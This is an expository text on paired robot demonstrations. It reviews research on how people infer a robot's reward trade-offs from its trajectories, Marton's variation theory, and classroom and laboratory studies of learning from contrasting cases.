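# Contrasting cases and variation theory as a basis for paired robot demonstrations

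## What a person can and cannot infer from watching one robot trajectory

Paired robot demonstrations are a proposed way of teaching people which goals a robot pursues and what it will give up for them. The teacher shows two trajectories, or complete runs from start to finish, that differ in one trade-off, such as how many extra steps the robot will take to stay out of mud. The idea is based on research showing that people often grasp a principle better when they compare cases than when they study them one by one. It also draws on variation theory, an account of learning from education research, in which one aspect should vary while the rest stay fixed. Whether these ideas are worth applying to robots depends first on how much a person already learns from a single trajectory.

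### A delivery robot and its reward function

Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, taught people about a small simulated delivery robot, and a slightly simplified version of it makes the basic terms concrete. The robot carries a package across a grid of squares. It loses 1 point for every step and 3 points for every mud patch it crosses, and it takes the route that loses the fewest points. (Lee's robot could also gain 3.5 points at a recharge station.)

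The grid, with its start, goal, walls and mud, is a *scene*. The robot's run through it, square by square, is a *trajectory*. Steps taken and mud patches crossed are *features*, things an onlooker could count along the way. Each feature has a *weight*, here −1 for a step and −3 for a mud patch, and the *reward function* is the rule that multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results:

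reward = −1 × (steps) − 3 × (mud patches)

Suppose the straight route takes four steps and crosses one mud patch, while a dry detour takes six steps. The straight route scores −7 and the detour −6, so the robot takes the detour. If a wall lengthens the detour to eight steps, the detour scores −8 and the robot goes through the mud.

The ratio of the two weights is a *trade-off*. For this robot, one mud patch counts against a route as much as three steps. Viewers may be able to learn this ratio but not the weights themselves, because doubling both weights doubles every score, which leaves the ranking of the routes and the robot's behavior unchanged. Lee therefore fixes the overall scale of the weights by convention and aims to teach only their proportions.

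### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

A planning program starts from a reward function and produces a trajectory. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, inferring from a trajectory which reward functions would have produced it. The strict form starts with a set of candidate reward functions, computes the best trajectory under each one in the given scene, and eliminates every candidate for which the observed trajectory was not the best. A looser form allows for imperfect behaviour. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), for example, assumes that a demonstrator chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Poor trajectories are then less likely than good ones but still possible, so a candidate that fits the observed trajectory badly loses probability without being eliminated.

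Engineers built these methods so that machines could learn from people. Cognitive scientists use the same reasoning to model how people interpret each other's actions, and several robotics groups now use it to model how people interpret robots' actions. On this account, a viewer who sees the robot walk round the mud tries to work out what trade-offs would lead it to take that route.

Some direct evidence suggests that people think this way. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had 25 people explain in writing their predictions about two simulated robots, one of which closely resembled the delivery robot. Fifteen reasoned mostly about trade-offs; one of them judged that a recharge station was not worth the detour. Two mostly copied what they had seen before. The others mainly restated the goal or described how confident or confused they felt. The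 people who weighed trade-offs also predicted the robots' behavior better than most of the rest did, but the comparison groups had only one to four people each, so this is only weak evidence.

Lee's results support the model less well. Participants watched a series of demonstrations in which coloured shapes stood in for mud and recharge stations, so that they could not rely on common sense. They then guessed the weights, and Lee checked only the signs, meaning whether participants knew which features added points and which subtracted them. For the delivery robot, 34 of 66 people who had seen only demonstrations got the signs right, as did 40 of 68 who had also received tests, feedback and remedial examples. People may well reason about rewards, but they do so less precisely than an algorithm does, even after many trajectories.

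### Why one trajectory leaves the trade-off open

Even a perfect reasoner could not fully infer a robot's reward weights from a single trajectory. Suppose a robot goes around a mud patch, although the detour takes two extra steps. *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) draws two conclusions from such a scene. Each step carries a penalty, since the robot took no needless ones, and entering the mud carries a penalty at least as large as that of two steps. Each conclusion is a linear inequality on the weights, known as a half-space constraint. The trajectory sets no upper limit on the mud penalty. Three robots that all lose 1 point per step, but lose different amounts in mud, can behave identically in that scene and differently in others.

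| Points lost per mud patch | Detour of 2 extra steps | Detour of 4 extra steps | Detour of 20 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | goes round | goes through | goes through |
| 5 | goes round | goes round | goes through |
| 30 | goes round | goes round | goes round |

A viewer who has seen only the two-step detour cannot tell which row is correct. A trajectory through the mud has the opposite limitation, since it gives an upper bound on the penalty but no lower bound. If the robot crosses the patch to save four steps, the penalty is at most 4 points and may be zero.

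The looser form of inference does not solve the viewer's problem and can mislead them. Suppose a viewer thinks the penalty for a mud patch is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 9 points, and compares just two routes: four steps with one mud patch, or six steps without. Under the exponential rule (with its noise setting at 1), a robot with a penalty of 1 goes round with probability 0.27, a robot with a penalty of 3 with probability 0.73, and a robot with a penalty of 9 almost always. After seeing the robot go round, the viewer should give the three penalties probabilities of about 0.13, 0.37 and 0.50. The viewer now considers 9 the most likely penalty, although the true penalty is 3. A harsher penalty makes the detour more likely, so seeing the detour raises the probability of both 3 and 9.

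A viewer can learn even less from some trajectories. If a scene has no mud, the robot's route provides no information about the mud penalty. All of this also assumes, as Lee does, that the viewer already knows which features matter. Someone who doesn't could attribute the detour to a preference for walking near walls.

### Why this matters when someone has to correct the robot

Suppose the packages hold electronics. The owner wants the robot to accept up to ten extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, but the robot has learned a penalty worth only three. The owner watches it take a two-step detour and sees nothing wrong, because a robot with the right penalty would have done the same. If the owner instead sees it cross mud to save four steps, they can tell that the penalty is too low, but not by how much. It could be worth just under four steps or be missing altogether.

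Merker and colleagues ran a similar test with a real robot arm that carried a mug across a table. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright, stay low, and keep away from a laptop and from people, but its training had neglected one of these aims. Twelve participants each gave it corrective demonstrations with no guidance, after watching one trajectory that followed the faulty reward function, and after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. The learned reward got slightly worse when participants had watched the trajectory (−0.016 on a normalised scale), as it did with no guidance (−0.018), but improved when the robot had named the feature (+0.021).

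That last advantage rested largely on a learning-algorithm setting that specified which feature the person had attended to. When Merker and colleagues applied the same setting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. With twelve people, the absence of a benefit from watching is also weak evidence. The participants' reports are more informative. They said that after watching the single trajectory, they often began correcting the wrong feature.

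A person who is shown the robot's weights instead of its trajectories still has to plan with them. To predict the delivery robot's route, they must find the plausible routes, count the steps and mud patches on each, and compare the totals. This takes more work when there are more features or the scores are closer.

Lee tested this with 204 participants and two simulated robots: the delivery robot, and one that could fetch a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its later steps. One group saw the weights as a bar chart with the exact numbers, which also appeared on every later page. Another learned from demonstrations, with tests and feedback along the way. A third got both. Everyone then predicted the robot's route in new scenes, and Lee measured *regret*, the reward lost by the predicted route compared with the best one. Average regret was 0.66 with weights alone, 0.24 with demonstrations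 and 0.22 with both. Yet the weights-only group rated their own understanding of the robot higher, at 4.21 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.65 for the demonstration group.

Most of the gap came from the skateboard robot, where regret was 1.07 with weights and 0.33 with demonstrations. For the delivery robot, regret was 0.25 with weights and 0.16 with demonstrations, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Lee's scale, those values equal losing about 1.2 and about 0.75 steps' worth of reward per prediction. The study also did not isolate the effect of trajectories, because the demonstration group had practised making predictions and the weights group had not.

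Sanneman and Shah had found the opposite in 2022. Lee reports that in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, printed weights beat demonstrations on both performance and people's own ratings. The method used to choose those demonstrations picked moments when the best and worst actions differ most, rather than scenes that show a trade-off precisely. Measurement may also explain some of the disagreement, because in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) the same two researchers had noted that there was no comprehensive way to assess people's understanding of rewards. Printed weights may therefore be enough for a simple task. They are probably a poor choice when competing routes have similar scores, and people who feel they have understood the weights may not have.

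### Choosing what to show

A robot at work takes the route with the best score, regardless of what a viewer can learn from it. People, by contrast, change their behaviour when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 participants each (*Showing versus Doing*, 2016), in which some people did a task and others had to show it to a partner. In the first, participants had to reach one of three possible goals on a grid. Those showing the task approached from a side that ruled out the other goals on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those only doing it.

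In the second experiment, coloured tiles were either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Teachers visited more kinds of safe tile and revisited squares more often, 1.38 times on average against 0.10 for the other participants. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm then recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' trajectories. However, the learner was a program, and extra steps in the game had no penalty. A delivery robot that retraced its path to teach a viewer would lose reward, and a viewer who assumed every step was optimal would misread it.

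The alternative is to keep the trajectory optimal and choose the scene. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, did this for a simulated self-driving car whose reward function weighed distance from other cars against speed, smoothness and reaching its goal. In most of the 21,216 highway scenes available, the car never had to respond to the one other vehicle, so a viewer could learn little about how it balanced safety against efficiency. Their program searched for the scenes that would most increase a viewer's belief in the true reward weights, given a model of how viewers infer. For a viewer using strict inverse reinforcement learning, one scene was enough, because every wrong candidate set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different trajectory in it.

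Huang and colleagues tested 161 people, who watched the selected scenes and then picked the car's trajectory from four options in each of six new scenes. The most successful selection came from a model that assumed viewers cannot tell apart trajectories that lie close together on the road. People who saw this selection did better than those who saw the strict model's single scene (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than those who saw eight random scenes. The researchers chose this model as the best of five such models only after seeing the scores.

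Which examples people saw made a large difference to their performance, while the number of examples made almost none (a correlation of 0.03). People who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle but never behind one did worse on the merge-behind test than people who had seen no merging at all, apparently because they took the car's choice in one scene for a fixed habit. When Huang and colleagues added scenes until every manoeuvre had appeared at least once, their selection narrowly outperformed the random scenes (p = 0.049, with no correction for the number of comparisons). But the procedure did not require the merge-ahead and merge-behind scenes to be similar, so a viewer who noticed the difference in behaviour still had to work out which of many differences between the scenes had caused it.

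## Variation theory and its claim that people notice only what they have seen vary

Teachers, too, have to choose examples whose differences learners can interpret. Variation theory describes which differences learners should see, and in what order. Its central claim is that people notice an aspect of something only if they have experienced that aspect varying while other things stayed the same. Ference Marton, an education researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, developed the theory from studies of the different ways students understand the same material. He later tested it in classrooms with Ming Fai Pang of the University of Hong Kong.

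### What a learner has to notice

Planning starts with the *object of learning*, which is what students should understand or be able to do after one or a few lessons. Marton and Pang (2006), in *On Some Necessary Conditions of Learning*, distinguish its content, such as supply and demand, from the capability students should gain, such as explaining a price change that is new to them. Kullberg, Ingerman and Marton (2024), in *Planning and Analyzing Teaching*, consider working out unfamiliar words from their context a suitable object of learning, but speaking Cantonese too broad to plan for in this way.

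An *aspect* is a way things can differ, such as colour. Red and green are *values* of that aspect. Some variation theorists call values "features", but in robotics a feature is something the reward function depends on.

A *critical aspect* is one that a learner needs to notice to master the object of learning but has not noticed yet. For example, besides learning the arm and leg movements, people learning to swim have to discover that they float better if they always keep some air in their lungs. Kullberg and colleagues take this example from Marton's book *Necessary Conditions of Learning*. Critical aspects can differ between learners, since someone who already breathes this way does not need a lesson on it.

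Expertise in a subject is therefore not enough to identify its critical aspects. Kullberg and colleagues describe an eighth-grade student who had to match equations to lines on a graph. The student knew that y = 3x + 2 was the line that leaned the most, but chose the flatter of two sloping lines. In everyday speech, a tower leans more the further it is from upright, and the student had apparently measured the lean from the vertical axis. The student needed to notice that slope is measured from the horizontal, which a teacher would probably not have foreseen from a list of the properties of straight lines.

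Sometimes the critical aspect is one that learners must ignore. Many children think that an angle with longer arms is a bigger angle. Runesson (2007) tested three classes in the fourth and fifth grades, and only 6%, 40% and 26% of the students could separate the size of an angle from the length of its arms.

### Four patterns of examples

Suppose a teacher wants a young child to learn what "red" means. The colour can stay the same or vary across the examples, and so can the object, which gives four patterns.

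| Pattern | Colour | Object | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | fixed | fixed | a red cup, then the same red cup again |
| Contrast | varies | fixed | a red cup and a green cup of the same shape |
| Generalization | fixed | varies | a red cup, a red sock and a red ball |
| Fusion | varies | varies | a red cup, a green sock and a blue ball |

Through repetition, the child learns that the word goes with this cup, but not which property of the cup it names. Contrast suggests that the word names the colour, because the two cups differ only in colour. Generalization then shows the child that the colour is separate from the cup. In fusion, colours and objects change together, as they ordinarily do.

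The lists differ slightly from text to text. *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, by Booth, Sharma and colleagues, adapts the theory for people learning about robots and includes repetition. Marton and Pang's 2006 list instead has *separation*, the condition that one aspect varies while the others stay fixed or vary at a different rate. Kullberg and colleagues treat separation as something that contrast and generalization both achieve.

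Contrast should come first, then generalization, then fusion. In an example from Kullberg and colleagues, a five-year-old named Mike counted a teacher's fingers and called the last one "ten", as if that were the finger's name. The teacher created a contrast by holding up that finger alone and saying it was only one, then holding up all ten and saying that now it was ten. She then held up other single fingers, calling each of them "one", so that Mike could see that the number did not depend on the finger.

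### The argument for contrast first

Marton's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Understanding something requires noticing its critical aspects, and keeping them in mind together.
2. Noticing an aspect requires experiencing variation in it.
3. Variation in one aspect stands out against a background that stays fixed.
4. Learners should therefore meet contrast before generalization.

The link between noticing and understanding is most convincing where seeing a problem differently makes it easier. Kullberg and colleagues give the example of a problem in which some number minus 8 equals 27. Students who see subtraction as a relation between a whole and its parts add 27 and 8, while students who see it only as taking away may try 32, 33, 34 and 35 until one fits. But understanding takes more than noticing. A student can see that the problem calls for addition and still add wrongly, and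 a person can notice both the mud and the extra steps on a robot's route and still misjudge how the two compare. Marton and Pang allow for this by presenting their conditions as necessary for learning, without claiming that they are sufficient. They also assume that students are paying attention and trying to learn.

Marton and Pang use the example of a shortsighted child to show that noticing depends on variation. Before getting glasses, the child cannot tell poor sight from a blurred world. With the first pair, the child's sight changes while the world stays the same, so the child can notice sight itself. Being told about an aspect does not replace seeing it vary. Marton and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that a professor may advise medical students to look at the colour of a patient's lips, but the advice would mean little if everyone's lips were the same colour.

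The usual alternative is induction, in which learners see many red things and work out what they have in common. Kullberg and colleagues reject it because, they argue, someone who cannot see the meaning in one example cannot see it in two. But a second example can rule out a wrong meaning. A child who hears "red" said of a ball may think it means "round", and a red sock rules that out, although neither object reveals the meaning by itself. The better argument against relying on induction alone is that no number of red objects can rule out "coloured", or simply "thing", as the meaning of "red". A green cup that the teacher calls "not red" rules out both. Variation theorists can add that a child who gives up "round" after seeing the sock must already be able to tell shape from colour, which is the kind of ability they are trying to explain. These points justify including a contrast among the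 examples, but they do not show that the other examples are useless.

A harder objection is that people often learn about an aspect that does not vary in front of them. In generalization, for example, every object on the table may be red, yet the theory's own sequence relies on the child learning something about red from them. Marton and Pang reply that learners can supply the variation from memory. A child who has seen green cups can compare the red objects with those, and a person whose sight gets worse can notice the change by remembering how well they used to see. On this view, everyone needs to experience the variation, but the lesson has to provide it only for learners who can't supply it themselves.

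This reply saves the theory, but it also means that no individual student's result could count against it. Students who learn without the prescribed pattern may have drawn on variation they remembered, and students who fail despite the pattern may not have noticed it, which Marton and Pang also allow. Their prediction about groups can still be tested: more students should learn when the lesson contains the pattern than when it does not. The benefit should also be smaller for learners who already have plenty of variation to draw on, such as adults who have spent their lives choosing between short muddy paths and long dry ones.

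One objection to requiring a fixed background is that people learn in ordinary life, where many things usually change at once. Marton and Pang concede that a student may be able to block out the other changes, but they expect this to be much harder. Their claim is therefore that learning is harder without a fixed background, and calling that background "necessary" is too strong.

One of the theory's own examples also departs from the rule. To teach children that arm length does not matter, Kullberg and colleagues use a wide angle with short arms and a narrow angle with long arms, so the figures differ in both respects. A strict contrast would keep the angle the same and lengthen only the arms. The mixed pair has its own advantage, because a child who judges size by the arms will choose the wrong angle and can be corrected. Laboratory experiments are better suited to testing whether one difference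 at a time generally works better, since they can control what varies far more closely than a lesson can.

The conclusion that contrast must come before generalization follows only for some learners. If a child cannot yet pick out colour, a row of red objects will teach them little about red, so the contrast has to come first. Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *How to Understand Your Robot*, add that people who can already pick out the relevant aspect can often learn directly from generalization. Even for beginners, the argument requires only that some contrast comes early. A teacher who alternated green cups with red socks from the start would meet this requirement. Marton and colleagues were more cautious in 2004, when they argued that separating aspects and then combining them is more efficient than never separating them, which does not imply that the reverse order fails.

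In 2013 Marton and Pang ran an experiment in a computer game to test the underlying idea that people acquire new meanings by seeing differences against a background of sameness, and they reported that the results supported it. But most of the evidence from real lessons comes from comparing whole classes.

### Lessons on supply, demand and price

The best-documented of these comparisons uses a problem in which two factors have opposite effects, much as the mud penalty and the length of a detour do for a robot. A product's price tends to rise when demand rises and fall when supply rises. If both rise at once, the result depends on which change is larger. Students who notice only one change, or who notice both but don't compare them, cannot predict the price.

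Marton and Pang studied five economics classes in Hong Kong, with 169 students aged 16 to 18, all from schools in the highest of three bands of academic attainment. Two teachers used variation theory to plan three lessons, and three others planned three lessons on the same topic without it. Each group of teachers met twice to plan for about five hours in total, and saw its own students' answers to a test beforehand. Both groups concluded from the answers that students had the most trouble comparing the sizes of the two changes. Pang and Marton (2005), in *Learning Theory as Teaching Resource*, describe the same lessons and students in more detail, so the two papers count as one study.

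Students answered two test questions before and after the lessons. One was about bird flu in Hong Kong, where the government killed about 1.2 million chickens in 1997 to stop the disease, yet the price of live chickens fell. A full explanation is that supply dropped, but demand dropped more because people were afraid of infection. The researchers sorted the answers by what students had taken into account: the product itself, demand alone, supply alone, changes in both, or the relative size of those changes as well. They counted each student's better answer. Two outside economics teachers checked the sorting on a sample of answers and interviews and rarely disagreed with it.

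Before the lessons, 46 of the 77 students in the theory group mentioned changes in both supply and demand, but none compared their sizes. In the comparison group, 44 of 92 mentioned both without comparing them, and one student compared them. After the lessons, 69 of the 77 in the theory group (90%) gave the full explanation, as did 26 of the 92 in the comparison group (28%).

Both groups had planned to change demand alone, then supply alone, then both together. The study therefore does not test whether separating two factors before combining them is better than presenting them together from the start, so it cannot support the prescribed order. The teachers differed in how thoroughly they carried out the plan, and they differed in several ways at once.

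The theory group used one product throughout, face masks during the SARS outbreak, which the students had lived through. Their lessons included small and large increases as well as decreases, first in demand and then in supply. The teachers then posed a puzzle from the news, asking why masks had become more expensive even though more were on sale. Later they added cases in which supply and demand moved in opposite directions. In these cases the sizes of the changes do not affect whether the price rises or falls, so students could contrast them with cases in which size matters.

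The comparison group planned to use slimming services for the increases and bus services for the decreases, so the product changed whenever the direction did. The group did not vary the size of the change when teaching demand or supply alone, and it left out the cases in which the two moved in opposite directions.

Any of these differences, or the masks themselves, might have produced the better results. Marton and Pang acknowledge that some examples are more interesting or easier to grasp than others, and that their theory does not deal with this.

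The teachers may also explain the result. The researchers chose the two theory teachers partly for their previous work with the theory, and a researcher showed them how to apply it to economics. Teachers who volunteer for such work and get this help might have obtained better results with any plan. The second theory teacher also watched the first one teach and discussed the lesson before giving it. Mårtensson, Runesson Kempe and Hansson (2024), in *Practicing variation theory beyond learning study*, found that the theory helped teachers to specify what their students needed to learn and to design tasks for it. Clearer planning could therefore explain some of the gain, although in Hong Kong both groups had already identified the same difficulty.

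The reported significance level (p < 0.001) was calculated as if each of the 169 students had been taught separately. But they sat in five classes, and students in each class shared a teacher, explanations and interruptions. Even if the researchers had randomly chosen which teachers used the theory, the two theory classes would have scored highest by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two classes out of five.

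Students may also have remembered the test, since the questions were the same both times. Pang and Marton checked this by interviewing ten students from each class about a new case, a toy rocket whose price rose sharply before the Lunar New Year and then fell back. Thirteen of the 20 students from the theory group compared the sizes of the two changes, as did 4 of the 30 from the other group. The theory group still did better, but both groups did worse than in writing, where 90% and 30% of the same students had given the full explanation. Some of what they learned apparently did not carry over to a new case, at least in conversation.

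An earlier study by the same two researchers (2003) had a similar design and outcome. It covered price elasticity (how strongly buyers and sellers respond to a change in price) and who ends up bearing the burden of a tax. More than 70% of the students whose teachers had used the theory gained a good grasp of the material, compared with fewer than 30% of the others. This success with different content makes it less likely that face masks were the whole explanation, but the study again compared groups of teachers who had planned different lessons.

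The results for individual classes in the later study are more informative than the totals, because the teachers did not all keep to their plans.

| Class | Planned with the theory | Same product throughout | All three price outcomes in one diagram | Students giving the full explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | almost | yes | 31 of 38 (82%) |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes, animated | 38 of 39 (97%) |
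| 3 | no | no | yes | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| 4 | no | no | no | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| 5 | no | yes | no | 2 of 33 (6%) |

Keeping the product the same does not explain this pattern. The teacher of Class 5 skipped the part about buses and used only slimming services, yet her class had the lowest score. Students disrupted her lesson, which may be part of the reason. Class 3 switched from slimming services to buses and still did far better than the other two comparison classes.

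The diagram fits the results more closely. All five teachers drew three separate graphs to show that when demand and supply both increase, the price can rise, fall or stay the same. The teachers of Classes 1, 2 and 3 also put the three outcomes into a single graph. In the theory group's version, demand increases by a fixed amount while supply increases by less, by the same amount or by more, and the price rises, stays the same or falls. The teacher of Class 2 turned this into a computer animation in which the curves and the price moved together.

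The teacher of Class 3 had never met the theory and had not planned to combine the graphs. Marton and Pang think he probably did so because his students seemed not to understand, and they noticed the importance of the combined graph only when explaining his results. An explanation found after seeing the results of five classes is a hypothesis that needs its own test. It is plausible, though, because the separate graphs contained the same three outcomes, and the combined graph let students compare them by looking instead of having to remember the earlier graphs.

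## Contrasting cases and how comparison helps people find a principle

Psychologists have run controlled experiments to test whether seeing examples together helps people learn. In most, some learners compare two or more examples while others study the same examples one at a time, receive an ordinary lesson, or study nothing. Learners who compare usually do better, but how much better depends on what they already know and what the teacher asks them to look for.

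### Contrasting cases, analogies and worked examples

*Contrasting cases* are examples chosen so that comparing them exposes a feature that people easily miss in one example alone. *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) illustrates the idea with scissors. A dressmaker's shears may look like any other scissors when seen alone. Comparing them with a barber's pair makes it easier to see that one of the shears' finger holes is larger than the other, which lets the dressmaker put in two or three fingers and cut more steadily.

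The method of contrasting cases comes from research on perception. In an early experiment that Schwartz and Bransford describe, some adults spent 12 minutes copying the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet, and others spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other. The adults who had contrasted the letters then learned their names faster than those who had copied them, who took as long as people who had never seen the letters.

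In an *analogy*, the cases look different but share a structure. For example, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once, and a doctor destroys a tumour by aiming several weak rays at it from different directions. The learner should notice that both bring weak forces together at one point. Contrasting cases often look alike, and the learner should notice how they differ.

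A *worked example* shows how to solve a problem step by step, and a learner can study it without comparing it to anything. Two worked examples become contrasting cases when a teacher puts them side by side to show how their methods differ.

### Structural alignment

A leading account of how comparison works is the structure-mapping theory of the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In this theory, people compare two cases through *structural alignment*, which means matching the corresponding parts. Suppose a viewer has two drawings of the delivery robot, one where it takes the two-step detour round the mud and one where a wall makes the detour four steps and it goes through. The viewer's comparison would go like this:

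1. *Match the parts.* The mud patch in one drawing corresponds to the mud patch in the other, and the short detour corresponds to the long one.
2. *See the shared relations.* In both scenes, the robot can avoid mud only by taking extra steps.
3. *See the differences.* Now that the detours are matched, the viewer can see that one is two steps longer, and that the robot's choice changed as well.

A difference between matching parts is called an *alignable difference*. If one scene had a recharge station and the other had nothing like it, that difference would not be alignable.

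Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, add two later steps to this account. After aligning the cases, learners keep a *schema*, a simplified version that omits the details the cases do not share. They then retrieve the schema and apply it when they meet a new case. In one experiment they describe, four-year-olds learned the made-up word "blicket" from either one hat or two. Children who had seen both a baseball cap and a fedora were more likely to extend the word to a sombrero than to an igloo, which had a similar shape and colour. Those who had seen one hat remained unsure what the word meant. The experiment was small, and the difference across its measures could have been due to chance.

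Learners can also match cases by the wrong features. Graulich and Lieber (2024), in *Why comparing matters*, review studies in which chemistry students sorted molecules by visible features, such as whether the atoms formed a ring, and overlooked how the molecules would react. A viewer could similarly treat two left turns as alike when the robot made them for different reasons.

### Studying cases side by side or one at a time

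To isolate the effect of comparison, an experiment has to give everyone the same cases and vary only whether people compare them. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, did this with novices learning negotiation strategies. A typical strategy in this line of research is the contingent contract, whose terms depend on what happens later. For example, if a buyer doubts a seller's claims about a machine, they can agree on a price that rises only if the machine performs as promised.

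In the first of their three experiments, people who had compared cases did better than people who had studied none. In the second, people who compared two cases did much better than people who studied the same two separately. Alfieri and colleagues list about 64 people in each group and an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.58. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of scores within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person who compared the cases outscored about 72% of those who studied them separately.

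The third experiment tested people in face-to-face negotiations, and those who had received more help with comparing used the strategy more often. However, Alfieri and colleagues calculate an average effect of only 0.07 for this experiment. Both results can be correct, because the average combines several measures and different amounts of help. Still, the small average is a reason not to expect the same benefit from every kind of comparison.

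Two other studies by the same three researchers support the main result. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (1999), business students who drew an analogy between two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy as students who received the cases separately. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (2003), teams that analysed two cases separately did no better than teams with no training. In a doctoral thesis, *Promoting the transfer of domain principle knowledge through brief example training*, Iris Rattley found that several kinds of short training with examples other than comparison also helped people use negotiation strategies, but did much less for their awareness of ethical issues.

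These studies taught people one strategy from different stories. In 2007, Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Jon Star tested something closer to paired robot demonstrations by showing students two ways to solve the same equation. Most students learn to solve 3(x + 2) = 6 by multiplying out the brackets first, but dividing both sides by 3 takes fewer steps. Over three lessons, 70 seventh-graders each worked with a partner to study worked examples. Some saw two solutions side by side and answered questions that compared them, while others saw the same solutions one at a time and answered questions about each. *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) summarises this experiment and those that followed it.

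Students who compared the methods became better at solving equations and more flexible: they knew more methods and chose efficient ones more often. Their understanding of the concepts was no better. The average effect over all the measures was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.74, so the overall benefit is uncertain even though two of the three kinds of knowledge improved. Rittle-Johnson and Star randomly assigned pairs of students within each class, so differences between teachers cannot explain the result, whereas they could in the Hong Kong economics lessons. But the two groups answered different questions as well as seeing different layouts. The experiment therefore shows the effect of comparing, but not whether the side-by-side layout would have helped without the questions.

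Later experiments found an exception. In a 2009 study of 236 students who had had little practice with equations, those who did not yet use algebra learned more when they saw the methods one at a time. When they had to compare methods, they seemed overwhelmed and completed less of the material. Students who already used some algebra learned more from comparing. This is probably because people can compare a new method with one they know, but struggle to keep two unfamiliar methods in mind at once.

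In a follow-up with 198 students, the researchers covered less material and allowed more time. Comparison then improved flexibility for beginners too, and the two groups did about equally well on the other measures. A third group, which studied one method on the first day and compared it with others on the second, learned the least. The researchers had expected this delay to help beginners. The result counts against the advice to teach one case thoroughly before introducing a contrast.

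Some attempts to use comparison failed. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues report five experiments by Reed and coauthors in which comparing two algebra word problems and their solutions did not help college students learn or transfer the method. The students often named similarities and differences that were too general or superficial to be useful.

Rittle-Johnson and colleagues also gave algebra teachers 141 pairs of worked examples to use throughout a school year. At the end of the year, the 781 students whose teachers had the materials knew no more algebra than 586 students whose teachers did not. Teachers used the materials in only 19 lessons on average, and 18% reported never using them, so the trial is weak evidence of what regular comparison would achieve. Greater use was associated with more skill at solving and graphing equations, but not with more flexibility, which had been the most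 consistent benefit in the shorter experiments.

For robot demonstrations, the exception for beginners matters most. Most adults can already recognise mud and a longer route, so they may compare two trajectories straight away. Viewers shown unfamiliar symbols, like the coloured shapes in Lee's experiments, may first need time to learn what the parts of the scene are.

### Looking for a pattern before hearing the explanation

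A viewer who has noticed a difference may still not know what it means. Schwartz and Bransford proposed that contrasting cases work best as preparation for an explanation, and tested this with psychology lessons for university students. The cases were simplified data from memory experiments. In one experiment, six people listed what happens on a visit to the doctor. Five mentioned checking in with the receptionist, but only one mentioned following the nurse. Students had to find and graph such patterns themselves.

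In the first experiment, 21 undergraduates analysed one set of data and read a summary of another, then heard a lecture that covered both. A week later, they had to predict the results of a new memory experiment, and their predictions drew mainly on the ideas behind the data they had analysed. This difference had not shown up on a true-or-false test, where they got about 93% right on both sets of ideas. In the second experiment, 18 graduate students analysed data before reading one chapter, and read and summarised another chapter. They made more predictions from the data they had analysed than from the chapter they had summarised, and reported spending similar amounts of time on both.

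The third experiment had three groups of 12 students:

| First activity (80 minutes) | Second activity (30 minutes) | Share of possible predictions made a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the data | Lecture | 43.8% |
| Analysing the data | More analysis | 16.7% |
| Summarising a chapter | Lecture | 14.6% |

Neither the cases nor the explanation was enough on its own. But all the students who analysed data received contrasting cases, and those who summarised a chapter did a different task with different material. The experiments therefore did not measure how much of the benefit came from the contrasts. The psychologist John Sweller similarly objected that the groups in this kind of study differed in several ways at once.

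Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, answered part of that objection by giving everyone the same cases. Their 128 eighth-graders received a worksheet about three companies that transport clowns by bus. Each company had two buses of different sizes but packed them equally tightly. Some companies packed their buses more tightly than others. One group learned the formula for density and applied it to the worksheet. The other had to invent a "crowdedness index" that worked for all three companies. Both groups did three more worksheets on density and speed, and the inventing group heard the standard explanation only at the end.

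| Test | Invented first | Told first |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the equal ratios from memory the next day | 75.5% | 52.3% |
| Redrawing surface details from memory the next day | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Solving word problems on density and speed | 70.1% | 75.2% |
| Using a ratio to describe the stiffness of trampolines, three weeks after the lessons | 53.5% | 23.0% |

The differences on surface details and word problems were not statistically significant. Students who had learned the formula first could therefore use it just as well, but they were less likely to see that a trampoline's stiffness is also a ratio of the weight on it to how far it stretches.

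A second experiment with 120 students had similar results, and the inventing group kept its advantage when the test showed only one trampoline. This suggests that they had learned to recognise a ratio, not just a habit of comparing cases. Schwartz and colleagues also filmed 24 pairs of students. Pairs inventing an index switched their attention between companies 20.1 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for those applying the formula, who mostly took the companies one at a time. Within each group, however, the pairs that switched more often did not remember the ratios better, so switching may be a sign of searching for a pattern rather than the cause of learning it.

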